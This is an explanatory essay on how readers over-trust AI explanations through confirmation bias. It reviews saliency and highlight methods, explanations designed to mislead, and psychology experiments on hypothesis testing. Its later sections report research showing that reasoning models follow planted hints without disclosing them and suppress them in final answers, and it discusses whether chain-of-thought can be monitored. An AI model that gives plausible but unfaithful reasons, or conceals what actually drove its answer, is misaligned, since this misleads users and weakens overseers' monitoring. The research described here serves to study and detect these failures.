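# Confirmation bias in people who read AI explanations, and the case for showing counterfactuals

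## What do AI explanations show, and what counts as over-trusting one?

AI systems that help people make decisions often give reasons for their answers. A diagnostic program marks the part of a scan behind its finding, and a chatbot writes a paragraph defending its reply. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that builds and tests such explanations, hope that they help people catch the system's mistakes. But a reason can sound right when the answer is wrong, and it may sound most convincing to someone who was already leaning towards that answer. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes. One proposed remedy is to also show people what would have changed the answer, why the system gave that answer instead of another, and what evidence counts against it. Whether this works depends partly on what the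 usual explanations show and partly on how researchers count the mistakes people make with them.

### Highlights, justifications and traces

A model explanation is anything presented to a person as the reason for an AI system's output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) covers the three forms that users of language models see most often: highlights, written justifications and reasoning traces.

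A highlight marks the parts of the input that supposedly mattered, such as words in a text or regions of an image. It is usually based on a list of scores, one for each word or feature, and LIME and SHAP are two especially well-known methods of computing them. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of one input by removing words or greying out patches, and records the model's output on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to those outputs, counting the copies nearest the original most heavily, and uses the weights in that sum as the scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which starts from the model's average output and measures how far the expected output moves as each feature becomes known. The size of a move can depend on which features came earlier,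 so SHAP averages over every possible order. The scores add up to the difference between the average output and the output for this input.

Scores can be negative. In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a doctor sees that "sneeze" and "headache" count towards a diagnosis of flu and "no fatigue" counts against it. For images, though, the same paper shows only the patches that favour the class being explained, so the user sees only evidence for the answer.

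A written justification is free text and may include facts that are not in the input. Developers can have the model answer first and then justify the answer, write the justification first and base the answer on it, or produce both together. If the answer comes first, the justification cannot have influenced it, even if the wording suggests that it did.

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes before its answer, which users see in full or as a summary. Researchers introduced chain-of-thought prompting, the technique that elicits these traces, mainly to get better answers to arithmetic and other multi-step problems, and the use of traces as explanations was something of a by-product. In Sun's formal description, the answer depends on the original input as well as on the trace, so it could depend on something the trace omits.

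### Plausible and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that earlier papers had often treated as one. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output.

An explanation can sound plausible without describing how the model reached its answer, and the reverse also happens. If developers train a text generator on explanations that people wrote and attach it to a classifier, it will produce sensible-sounding reasons, but nothing in its training ties them to what happened inside the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues found the reverse when they ran LIME on a program that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. For one post, the words that mattered included "Posting",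 "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. Readers would not accept those as reasons, yet they described the classifier rather well, because "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class. The explanation was useful because the researchers could see from such implausible reasons that the 94% accuracy gave them little reason to trust the classifier.

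People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's judgments of an explanation measure its plausibility, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Better decisions do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this heat map because the silly-looking explanations would make them distrust the wrong answers, even though none of the markings would show how the model reached its answers.

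Jacovi and Goldberg also show how a reader can go wrong, using an invented film review in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020): "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The model wrongly classifies the review as negative, and the explanation highlights "disappointed", which looks like a fair reason. In the example, however, the model has learned a stronger link between negative reviews and the word "Iran" than between negative reviews and "disappointed" (people also write "not disappointed"). Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the classification to positive.

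In the imagined system, one part selects words and another predicts from the selected words alone. In the usage that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, the highlight still counts as faithful because the predicting part received only "disappointed", but they call it misaligned with what a reader would take it to mean. The highlight is unfaithful as an account of how the whole system reached "negative".

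Scores for the whole system could look different. In an invented example where the two words are the only features, the model's average estimate that a review is negative is 0.40. It rises to 0.48 with "disappointed" alone, 0.70 with "Iran" alone and 0.74 with both. "Iran" adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.26 if it comes second, so its SHAP score is the average, 0.28. The score for "disappointed", calculated the same way, is 0.06. A highlight based on these scores would mark "Iran", and many readers would think the system had malfunctioned.

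A plausible explanation can still be true. For language models that explain their own answers, the evidence is mixed. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is sceptical, arguing that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its prediction and without any information about that process. But in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), seeing a model's explanations made other models 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting its behaviour. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Because the predictors were models, the result does not show how much a human reader would gain. Explanations can also become more faithful and more plausible together. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models edited an input to change their own verdict. Each doubling in model size went with a 12-point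 rise in the share of edits that worked, and the larger models' edits also overlapped more with the passages that people gave as reasons. These averages are encouraging, but they do not show whether "disappointed" was the real reason for a model's verdict on one film review.

### Counting mistakes with an AI's answers

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, and the two can come apart. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, note that a person may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them, or may have to rely on a system they do not trust much. What people do with each answer is easier to pin down:

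| | The AI's answer is right | The AI's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| **The person rejects it** | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Someone who accepts "negative" for the film review is overrelying, however reasonable "disappointed" looked.

Some researchers use a stricter definition. They ask for the person's own answer before showing the AI's, and count overreliance only if the person was right at first and switched to the AI's wrong answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this definition and reasonably cautions that nobody can infer reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start, since a reader who already thought the review was negative would have called it negative without any help. But the strict definition leaves out a case that matters for the study of confirmation bias, in which a person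 starts out wrong, sees the AI make the same mistake, reads a neat explanation and becomes more confident. In the sample that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten experiments used the broad definition, ten used the strict one, and two used a scheme with a separate label for shared errors. Two papers can therefore both report overreliance but measure different things.

Totals can mislead under any definition of over-trust. In an invented example, the AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions. With only two possible answers, a person who rejects a wrong one always gets the right one.

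| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 60 (75%) | 72 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 10 (50%) | 15 (75%) |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | 10 (50%) | 5 (25%) |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 70 | 77 |

Accuracy rises by seven points, but overreliance also rises, from half of the AI's errors to three quarters. People accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, and the gap between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones shrinks from 25 points to 15. By that measure, they have become worse at telling the two apart. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, describe the human's ability to complement the AI as the central promise of keeping a human in the loop. In this case, a person who accepted every answer without reading it would score 80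 and do better than both groups.

The gain also depends on how often the AI is right. The explanations raise acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by 25, so the same change in behaviour would lower people's accuracy if the AI were right less than 62.5% of the time. Even when the AI is right 80% of the time, the explanations lead people to accept 12 more right answers and 5 more wrong ones out of every 100, which is a net loss if accepting a wrong answer does more than 2.4 times the harm of rejecting a right one.

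With a different explanation, people might accept 80% of the right answers and 35% of the wrong ones. They would make 77 correct decisions (64 right answers accepted and 13 wrong ones rejected), the same score as before, but they would accept 7 wrong answers instead of 15. Schoeffer makes the general point in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that two interventions can raise accuracy equally by changing reliance in very different ways, and that blindly following the AI more often can raise expected accuracy without making people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

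The overall rate at which people follow the AI also doesn't show, on its own, whether they rely on it appropriately. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow two thirds of its recommendations, their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they follow. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore compares people with a rational decision-maker on the same task and splits their shortfall into the part caused by following the AI too often or too seldom and the part caused by failing to distinguish the cases where they should follow it from those where they shouldn't.

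A recent experiment found a milder version of the invented case. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised the acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The odds of a correct decision rose by about 16%, but there was no sign that people had got better at spotting errors.

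The same experiment varied whether people saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. Showing these conclusions produced results closer to the invented case. People accepted right advice more often, up from 69.8% to 74.7%, but rejected wrong advice less often, down from 41.9% to 35.8%. Overall accuracy rose by 2.2 points, too little to rule out chance. Mishra and colleagues traced the effect to the cars for which the AI reached the same conclusion from both. People treated this agreement as support for the answer, even though the AI was right no more often on those cars than on the rest.

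### Three biases that can look alike

More than one habit of mind leads to overreliance. Automation bias means favouring advice because it comes from a machine. Anchoring means staying near the first value one sees. Confirmation bias, unlike the other two, starts from a belief the person already holds.

A reader with confirmation bias accepts "negative" for the film review because she already thought the review was negative, and she takes the word "disappointed" as support. A reader with automation bias has no firm view and accepts "negative" because she assumes software is good at this sort of task, so she would have accepted "positive" just as readily. Anchoring is easiest to see with numbers. A reader asked to rate the review's warmth from 0 to 10 might say 4 after seeing the AI's rating of 3, when she would have said 6 on her own.

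When an AI contradicts a person, automation bias still makes them more likely to accept its answer, but confirmation bias makes them more likely to reject it. If the AI is right, rejecting its answer is underreliance. Researchers who count only how many wrong answers people accept therefore cannot distinguish the two biases, and they miss the correct answers that people reject because of confirmation bias.

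Asking people for their own answer first helps because it records their prior belief, and Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments did so. But that first answer can also act as an anchor. Someone who sticks to it may be interpreting the explanation to favour a prior belief, or may just be anchored to the answer they gave. To show confirmation bias, an experiment has to show that people with different prior beliefs sought out, read or weighed the same explanation differently.

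## What can a convincing highlight hide?

Models that work in different ways can produce the same highlight. The model may have based its verdict on the film review on the word "disappointed", or it may have based it on "Iran", with a system picking "disappointed" to highlight only afterwards. A reader who finds "disappointed" a sensible reason has little cause to wonder whether the model used it.

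### Systems that choose the words first

The film-review example should be the easy case, because the predictor sees only the words the selector picks. In Jacovi and Goldberg's notation, the selector turns the text *x* into a mask *h*, with a one or a zero for each word, and the predictor receives *h* ⊙ *x*, the text with the words marked zero blanked out. It seems that the blanked-out words could not have affected the answer.

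But the selector has read the full text. If its training rewards right answers, it can settle on an answer itself and encode that answer in its choice of which words to highlight. It could highlight words near the start of a text for "positive" and near the end for "negative", and the predictor could then get the answer from the words' positions without using their meaning. It could also highlight commas for one class and full stops for another. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. The highlight still counts as faithful, but a reader learns nothing useful from it.

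To find out whether real systems leave room for this, they tested three published designs: Lei and colleagues' from 2016, Bastings and colleagues' from 2019, and FRESH, by Jain and colleagues, from 2020. They trained a separate classifier to guess each system's decisions from the ones and zeros alone, without the text. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses, with a dash where they could not get the training to converge.

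| Task | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences (2 classes) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| News topic (4 classes) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (2 classes) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Findings of clinical trials (3 classes) | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| Newsgroup (20 classes) | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |

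For the film reviews, the pattern of marks alone was enough to predict 69.1% of the decisions made by the system of Lei and colleagues. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this leaves open the possibility that a predictor uses the pattern, but doesn't prove that any does.

Chance is also a lenient baseline, because sports and business reports may differ in punctuation, capitalization and length before anyone highlights a word. In a second experiment, Jacovi and Goldberg predicted the decisions from the length of the highlighted text and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters, and compared the results with predictions from the same features of the full text. For news topics, the full text gave 41.4%, and the highlights gave between 43.3% and 47.7%. Across all the tasks, the gain was under seven points. The highlights therefore seem to carry information that a reader would never think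 to look for, though perhaps not much.

The film review illustrates a different failure, in which the selector bases its decision on one word but passes a different word to the predictor. Suppose developers trained the selector to imitate the words that people mark as their reasons. People rarely want to name a country as their reason for disliking a film, so the selector learns to mark "disappointed" instead. To use invented numbers, suppose 60% of reviews containing "disappointed" are negative, but 95% of those that also contain "Iran" are. If the selector passes on "disappointed" only when "Iran" is also present, then 95% of the reviews in which the predictor receives "disappointed" are negative, and it learns to treat a fairly weak sign of a negative review as a near-certain one. Jacovi and Goldberg compare this to lying, which is a strong word for a side effect of training, but a reader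 would still come away with a false belief.

A highlight that is easier to read can be less informative. In another of their invented examples, two systems classify a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive. One marks only the word "nice", while the other marks enough of the review to summarise it. "Nice" is easier to take in, but readers can't tell from it whether the holder's sturdiness counted towards the verdict, since the selector may have taken the sturdiness into account before choosing that word.

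### Who gains from a plausible explanation?

Jacovi and Goldberg think it would be a mistake for developers to respond by demanding highlights that look more like the ones people would draw, although researchers already measure plausibility by comparing a system's highlights with human ones. The film review shows the problem, since training on human highlights led the system to highlight "disappointed" when it should have highlighted "Iran".

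Jacovi and Goldberg base their argument on the reasons people explain things, which include teaching, checking someone's understanding, assigning blame, and persuading. Persuasion is a goal of the person or system giving the explanation, but the person receiving it wants to know how the system reached its decision, even when the decision is right. A developer who rewards a system for plausible explanations therefore pursues an aim that its users don't share. The conflict is worst when the answer is wrong, because a plausible reason then makes a bad error look innocent. Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, but they don't object to explanations that people can follow. Users who understand the steps the model took can judge for themselves whether those steps were sensible.

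Their remedy reverses the order of work:

1. The predictor reads the full text and gives an answer.
2. The selector marks words as evidence for that answer.
3. The system runs the predictor on the marked words alone and keeps the highlight only if the answer stays the same.

Because the answer now comes first, the selector can no longer influence it or encode it in the highlight. The change also avoids a loss of accuracy. Systems that select first usually make more mistakes than ordinary classifiers that read the whole text; on film reviews, the design by Lei and colleagues made about 22% more.

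The check guarantees only that the marked words are enough to produce the same answer. Jacovi and Goldberg do not claim that the highlight covers everything that mattered. "Nice" would probably pass the check for the book holder. "Disappointed" could pass for the film review, provided the predictor classifies a text containing only that word as negative, even if "Iran" did more to determine the prediction for the whole review. This limitation is partly why they propose highlights that contrast the answer with an alternative.

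### What readers take from the colours

Even when a highlight is faithful, readers still have to interpret it. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested how well they do this in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. Fifty crowdworkers each saw 150 sentences with words shaded in red, supposedly by a model that was judging sentiment. For one word in each sentence, they rated from 1 to 7 how important the word had been to the model. The shading was random, so there was no model behaviour to recognise, and the only correct guide to a word's importance was its colour.

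Colour had by far the largest influence on the ratings, so people mostly read the highlights as intended. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word fills a bigger coloured box. People rated words in short sentences as more important than equally red words in long ones. Ratings also rose gradually during the session.

Participants rated strongly positive or negative words higher than neutral words of the same colour, which is the result most relevant to confirmation bias. They seem to have mixed what the colours indicated with what they would have relied on themselves. One participant gave a full stop only a 3 despite its red shading, explaining that it was unclear why a full stop would matter.

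Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and again with 60 English speakers and scores from a real model. Word length distorted the ratings in all three studies. The evidence for an effect of emotional words is weaker. That effect did not reappear with the real scores, and the German study did not test for it, although the German participants' comments again mixed their own opinions with the colours. Replacing the shading with bar charts removed the effect of word length, but it doesn't solve the problem of unfaithful scores, which a bar chart displays as clearly as faithful ones.

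### Heat maps that survive the loss of the model

For images, the usual highlight is a heat map called a saliency map, which shows which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a dog photograph for which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". A viewer who saw only the husky map would notice that it covered the dog and feel reassured. Maps often trace edges, so those for many classes can look alike, and Rudin points out that they could be identical even for a model that is always wrong. She therefore objects to demonstrating a method with maps for the correct class only.

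In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. The simplest maps use the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. Other methods refine it. In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained image classifier's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down until no learned weights were left. If a map explains what the model has learned, it should stop resembling the original map as the weights are replaced.

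The maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, a method that works from the network's last convolutional layer. No matter how much of the model was randomized, the maps did not change for Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, or for Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM.

A third group gave mixed results, which pose the greatest difficulty for anyone who judges maps by eye. With integrated gradients, which adds up gradients over a series of scaled copies of the image, viewers could still make out the bird after several rounds of randomisation. But randomisation almost immediately scrambled the signs of the scores, which separate evidence for the class from evidence against it. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, the new maps still ranked the pixels much as the original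 had, but the correlation dropped to zero when they included them.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels so that they were unrelated to the pictures. The networks memorised the labels to more than 95% accuracy but did no better than guessing on new images. Some of the resulting saliency maps still followed the object's shape closely enough that an analyst could have taken them for genuine. The researchers made the same point with an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without training or a classifier. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps.

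These problems don't discredit saliency maps in general. When *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the checks, every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to the randomisation. So did the maps from a newer kind of image model in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing the checks doesn't prove that a map is accurate, because it can change when the network is randomised and still mark the wrong region when the network is intact. But highlights can be both faithful and useful, as when the highlighted word "Posting" exposed a bad newsgroup classifier. A good map and an edge detector may both trace the bird, though, and people can tell them apart only by intervening on the model.

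### Explanations built to mislead

The misleading highlights described so far were accidental, but in *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) set out to mislead people. They asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a model should use when it advises judges on bail. The students most wanted it to consider earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court, and they unanimously ranked race and gender as the most important facts to leave out. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted it to consider.

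Next they wrote three explanations of the model, each a set of if-then rules that matched its predictions almost perfectly. They showed 41 of the students either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail record and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Would trust it |
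|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

An explanation can leave out race and still match the predictions of a model that uses it, because other features in the data correlate with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this for the extreme case of two features that always have the same value. If the model uses only the second and the explanation mentions only the first, their predictions agree on every case, so comparing them can't reveal the difference. An explanation can also mention race when the model doesn't use it. Rudin imagines a model that predicts new arrests from age and criminal record, with an explanation that mentions race because race correlates with both. A reader would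 wrongly conclude that the model uses race.

The bail experiment had only about ten students per group, and they answered a question about trust without making any bail decisions. All of them disapproved of using race and gender, so the experiment had no opposing group for comparison and can't count as a test of confirmation bias. It does show how much a list of acceptable-looking reasons can affect trust, even when readers have been warned that the explanations are only correlational. In a small follow-up, six other students could question the model interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it.

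Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) note in *Why do explanations fail?* that LIME and SHAP rest on different assumptions and can give different accounts of the same prediction even when both work as intended. A company that wanted to defend an unfair decision could run several methods and publish the account that looked best, without having to write a false one.

### Reasons in words

Written justifications and reasoning traces look more informative than coloured words because they can show how the evidence led to the answer. They are harder to test, because nobody has a full list of what influenced a language model. Researchers therefore add an influence themselves, by asking the same question with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably made the difference, and they check whether the hint appears in the trace.

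Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In some prompts, the correct answers to the worked examples followed a pattern, and in others someone suggested an answer. The models' answers shifted in response, but their written reasoning did not mention the cause. Anthropic's researchers applied a similar test to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful traces were longer, so a thorough-looking trace was no more trustworthy.

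Young ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 multiple-choice questions and more than 10,000 cases in which a hint changed the answer. An acknowledgment of the hint appeared in 69.7% of the traces from those cases, ranging from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. It was 79.4% when the hint was a claim that someone had obtained the answer by breaking into a database, but only 35.5% when it was a claim that the model had given that answer in an earlier conversation.

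These percentages are less reliable than they look. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here against 39% in Anthropic's test, and Young suggests that his more explicitly worded hints are one reason. The scoring method can matter even more. For hints that quoted a Stanford professor's opinion, one method put acknowledgement at 97.3% and another at 53.9%. The first accepted any trace containing a phrase such as "the professor believes", while the second asked a language model whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A trace that mentions the professor but argues for the answer on other grounds could pass the first and fail the second. Tests can also count answers that changed by luck. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by asking open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance.

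Young also compared the traces with the final answers that users see. A rough keyword count found the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as the models suppressing what they had recognised. Some of the gap may exist because short answers give few reasons of any kind, but someone who reads only the answer still misses the hint.

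The newest results are somewhat more encouraging. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models with hints hidden in puzzles, such as a long multiplication the model had to solve before it could use the hint. For every combination of model and puzzle type, the model followed a hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time. Models tended to write out the decoding even when they could have done it without writing it down. However, the prompts didn't tell them to hide it, and the use of simple hints that need no working out may be harder to detect.

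A trace may mention the hint without having produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) treats whether the trace mentions the hint and whether the answer depends on the trace as separate questions. To test the second, researchers alter the trace, for instance by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and see whether the answer changes.

Planted hints are artificial. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for causes that nobody had planted. Their system takes prompts largely from real conversations, collects 30 responses to each, and flags surprising behaviour. An AI investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find what makes the behaviour appear or disappear. In reasoning models, the system found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even with the full trace available, and some traces that were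 plainly unfaithful.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity could help another AI predict which edits would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved on reading the conversation alone. Their output usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour but almost never identified one as the cause of the other, and Rudin criticised heat maps for much the same reason.

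The investigator writes an explanation for each case. Karvonen and colleagues say these explanations are often compelling, but don't treat them as the truth because many are probably partly wrong. Instead, they score everything by the results of the edits. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that generates random numbers. The investigator blamed the names "max" and "min", which suggest a range that the code does not produce. That explanation sounds right, and it could be tested by changing the names. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with the original names, and only once when they were changed to "a" and "b".

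## Why does a plausible explanation strengthen a belief it does not test?

Most people who read an explanation don't test it the way the investigator tested the one for Gemma's coding mistake. They check whether the reason fits the answer, and if it does, they become more confident, even though a false reason might have fit just as well. Psychologists began studying this habit long before AI systems gave explanations, and one of their earliest experiments used three numbers.

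### The rule behind 2, 4, 6

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each choice, and he told them after each set whether it fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "numbers in increasing order", but the example suggests a narrower one, such as "numbers that go up in twos".

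Six students announced the right rule on their first try, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced any. Students who went wrong typically tried sets such as 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24, heard "yes" each time and took that as proof. But the real rule was only that the numbers go up, so every set that goes up in twos would get a "yes". The set 1, 4, 9 would have exposed the mistake at once, because it fits the real rule but breaks the suspected one.

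The successful students tried an average of eight sets before announcing a rule, and the others fewer than four. The successful students tried 1.79 sets that conflicted with the ideas they had written down for each set that agreed with them, compared with 0.24 for the others. In 18 of the 22 failures, the reason a student gave for the first set became all or part of the wrong rule.

Correction did not always help. In 16 of 31 cases, the next set of numbers a student tried still fitted the rule Wason had just rejected. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. One of them, who gave up after 45 minutes, first proposed that the middle number was the average of the outer two, and then that the third number was the second plus the difference between the first two, which is the same rule. Wason compares this to magic, where people can always blame a failed spell on its pronunciation.

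Wason also considers a more charitable explanation, that the students may have assumed only one rule could fit, as in the number puzzles on intelligence tests. Of the 13 who announced just one wrong rule, ten got it right at the next attempt. Being told once that they were wrong was enough for those ten, but people reading an AI's explanation seldom get that kind of correction.

None of the students had any reason to care whether numbers went up in twos. Confirmation bias can protect a belief that someone wants to keep, but a one-sided search for evidence is enough to produce it. An explanation may encourage such a search by giving the reader a reason to stop looking. Once she has "disappointed" as a reason to call the film review negative, she may not go back to the word "Interesting" at the start.

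### When it makes sense to look for a "yes"

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, think "confirmation bias" is a poor name for what Wason's students did. They call it a positive test strategy, which means testing a hypothesis on cases where it predicts that something will happen, or on cases where that thing is already known to have happened. This need not protect the hypothesis, because a positive test can fail. Whether it can fail in practice depends on how the hypothesis and the truth overlap. For a student who believes that the numbers go up in twos, there are three possibilities:

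| The real rule | Sets that can expose the mistake |
|---|---|
| Increasing numbers (broader) | Only sets that do not go up in twos, such as 2, 4, 7 |
| Consecutive even numbers (narrower) | Only sets that go up in twos, such as 1, 3, 5 |
| Three even numbers (partly overlapping) | Both kinds, such as 1, 3, 5 or 4, 6, 2 |

Of the three arrangements, Wason had chosen the only one in which positive tests could never fail. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", a student who avoided positive tests would have been just as stuck.

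Outside the laboratory, positive tests are often the better choice. Suppose 100 people in 10,000 have an illness, and a doctor's hypothesis picks out 100 people, of whom 40 have it. It wrongly includes 60 healthy people and misses 60 ill ones. The doctor would find a mistake in 60% of the people the hypothesis picked out, by using positive tests, but in only 0.6% of the other 9,900.

Klayman and Ha derive the general result. Let *t* be the share of all cases that have the property and *h* the share that the hypothesis picks out. Let *z*₊ be the chance that a case it picks out turns out to lack the property, and *z*₋ the chance that a case it leaves out turns out to have it. Then

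*z*₊ = 1 − *t*/*h* + *z*₋ × (1 − *h*)/*h*

If the hypothesis picks out about the right number of cases, so that *h* equals *t*, this becomes *z*₊ = *z*₋ × (1 − *t*)/*t*. When fewer than half of cases have the property, a positive test is therefore more likely than a negative one to expose an error. Klayman and Ha argue that most of the things people try to explain are this rare, and that people may overuse positive tests because they usually work.

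Testing a hypothesis by looking for a "yes" fails when the hypothesis is narrower than the truth, as in Wason's task, or when the result would be the same whether or not the hypothesis was true. In experiments by Snyder and Swann, people testing whether someone was an extrovert often chose to ask what that person would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts give similar answers to that question. Klayman and Ha blame the choice of question rather than the search for a "yes". "Are you shy?" also invites a "yes" from a suspected introvert, but extroverts would answer it differently. Later studies found that people tend to choose reasonably informative questions when they have the option.

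A reader who suspects that the model relies on "disappointed" could run a positive test by giving it other reviews that contain the word. If the model relied on "Iran" alone, it would rate some of those reviews positive, and she would see that she was wrong. If either word were enough for a negative verdict, it would rate them all negative, and, like Wason's students, she wouldn't learn that her guess was too narrow. A reader who only looks at the highlight hasn't run even this test. As with the question about the party, she might have seen the same highlight whether or not her suspicion was right.

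In a variation on Wason's task, Tweney and colleagues kept the rule but changed the feedback, calling increasing sets "DAX" and all others "MED". People did much better, even though they tried fewer sets that they expected to fail. They treated DAX and MED as two rules and looked for positive examples of each. Apparently, naming the alternative was enough to help them, and they did not have to become more sceptical.

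### The same study, read by two sides

In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) argued that people with strong opinions accept evidence for their own side at face value and examine evidence for the other side critically. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 24 firm supporters of the death penalty and 24 firm opponents (Guess and Coppock, 2020, describe the experiment in detail). Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. For each study, they saw the result first, then a description of the method with criticisms of it. The researchers swapped the two methods between sessions so that neither conclusion always had the better method behind it.

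The students rated how convincing each study was, on a scale from −8 to 8:

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| Study finding no deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Lord and colleagues also made the bolder claim that reading the same mixed evidence had driven the two sides further apart. Supporters of the death penalty reported moving 1.5 points towards it, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points away from it.

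The finding about ratings has held up much better than the bolder claim that mixed evidence polarizes people. When Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure with 118 people online, supporters again found the study that favored their side more convincing, by 4.1 points, and opponents did too, by 2.2. The participants also reported moving apart, as the students had. But the original experiment had no comparison group, because everyone read the same mixed evidence, and it relied on the students' own estimates of how their views had changed. None of the earlier replications that measured attitudes before and after found polarization. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for each side, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that actual polarization after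 mixed evidence happens, but not often.

People can therefore think poorly of a study and still learn from it. The lopsided ratings may not even have been irrational, because someone with good grounds for a belief has some reason to doubt a study that contradicts it. But a supporter counts her own opinion as evidence if she decides a study is sound because it agrees with her, and then becomes surer of her view because a sound study supports it.

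In two experiments in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996), people spent longer examining arguments against their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. The belief need not be political. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief* (Masnick and Zimmerman), 94 people said what they expected a study to find before reading the report, and they rated its methods more highly when the result matched their expectation.

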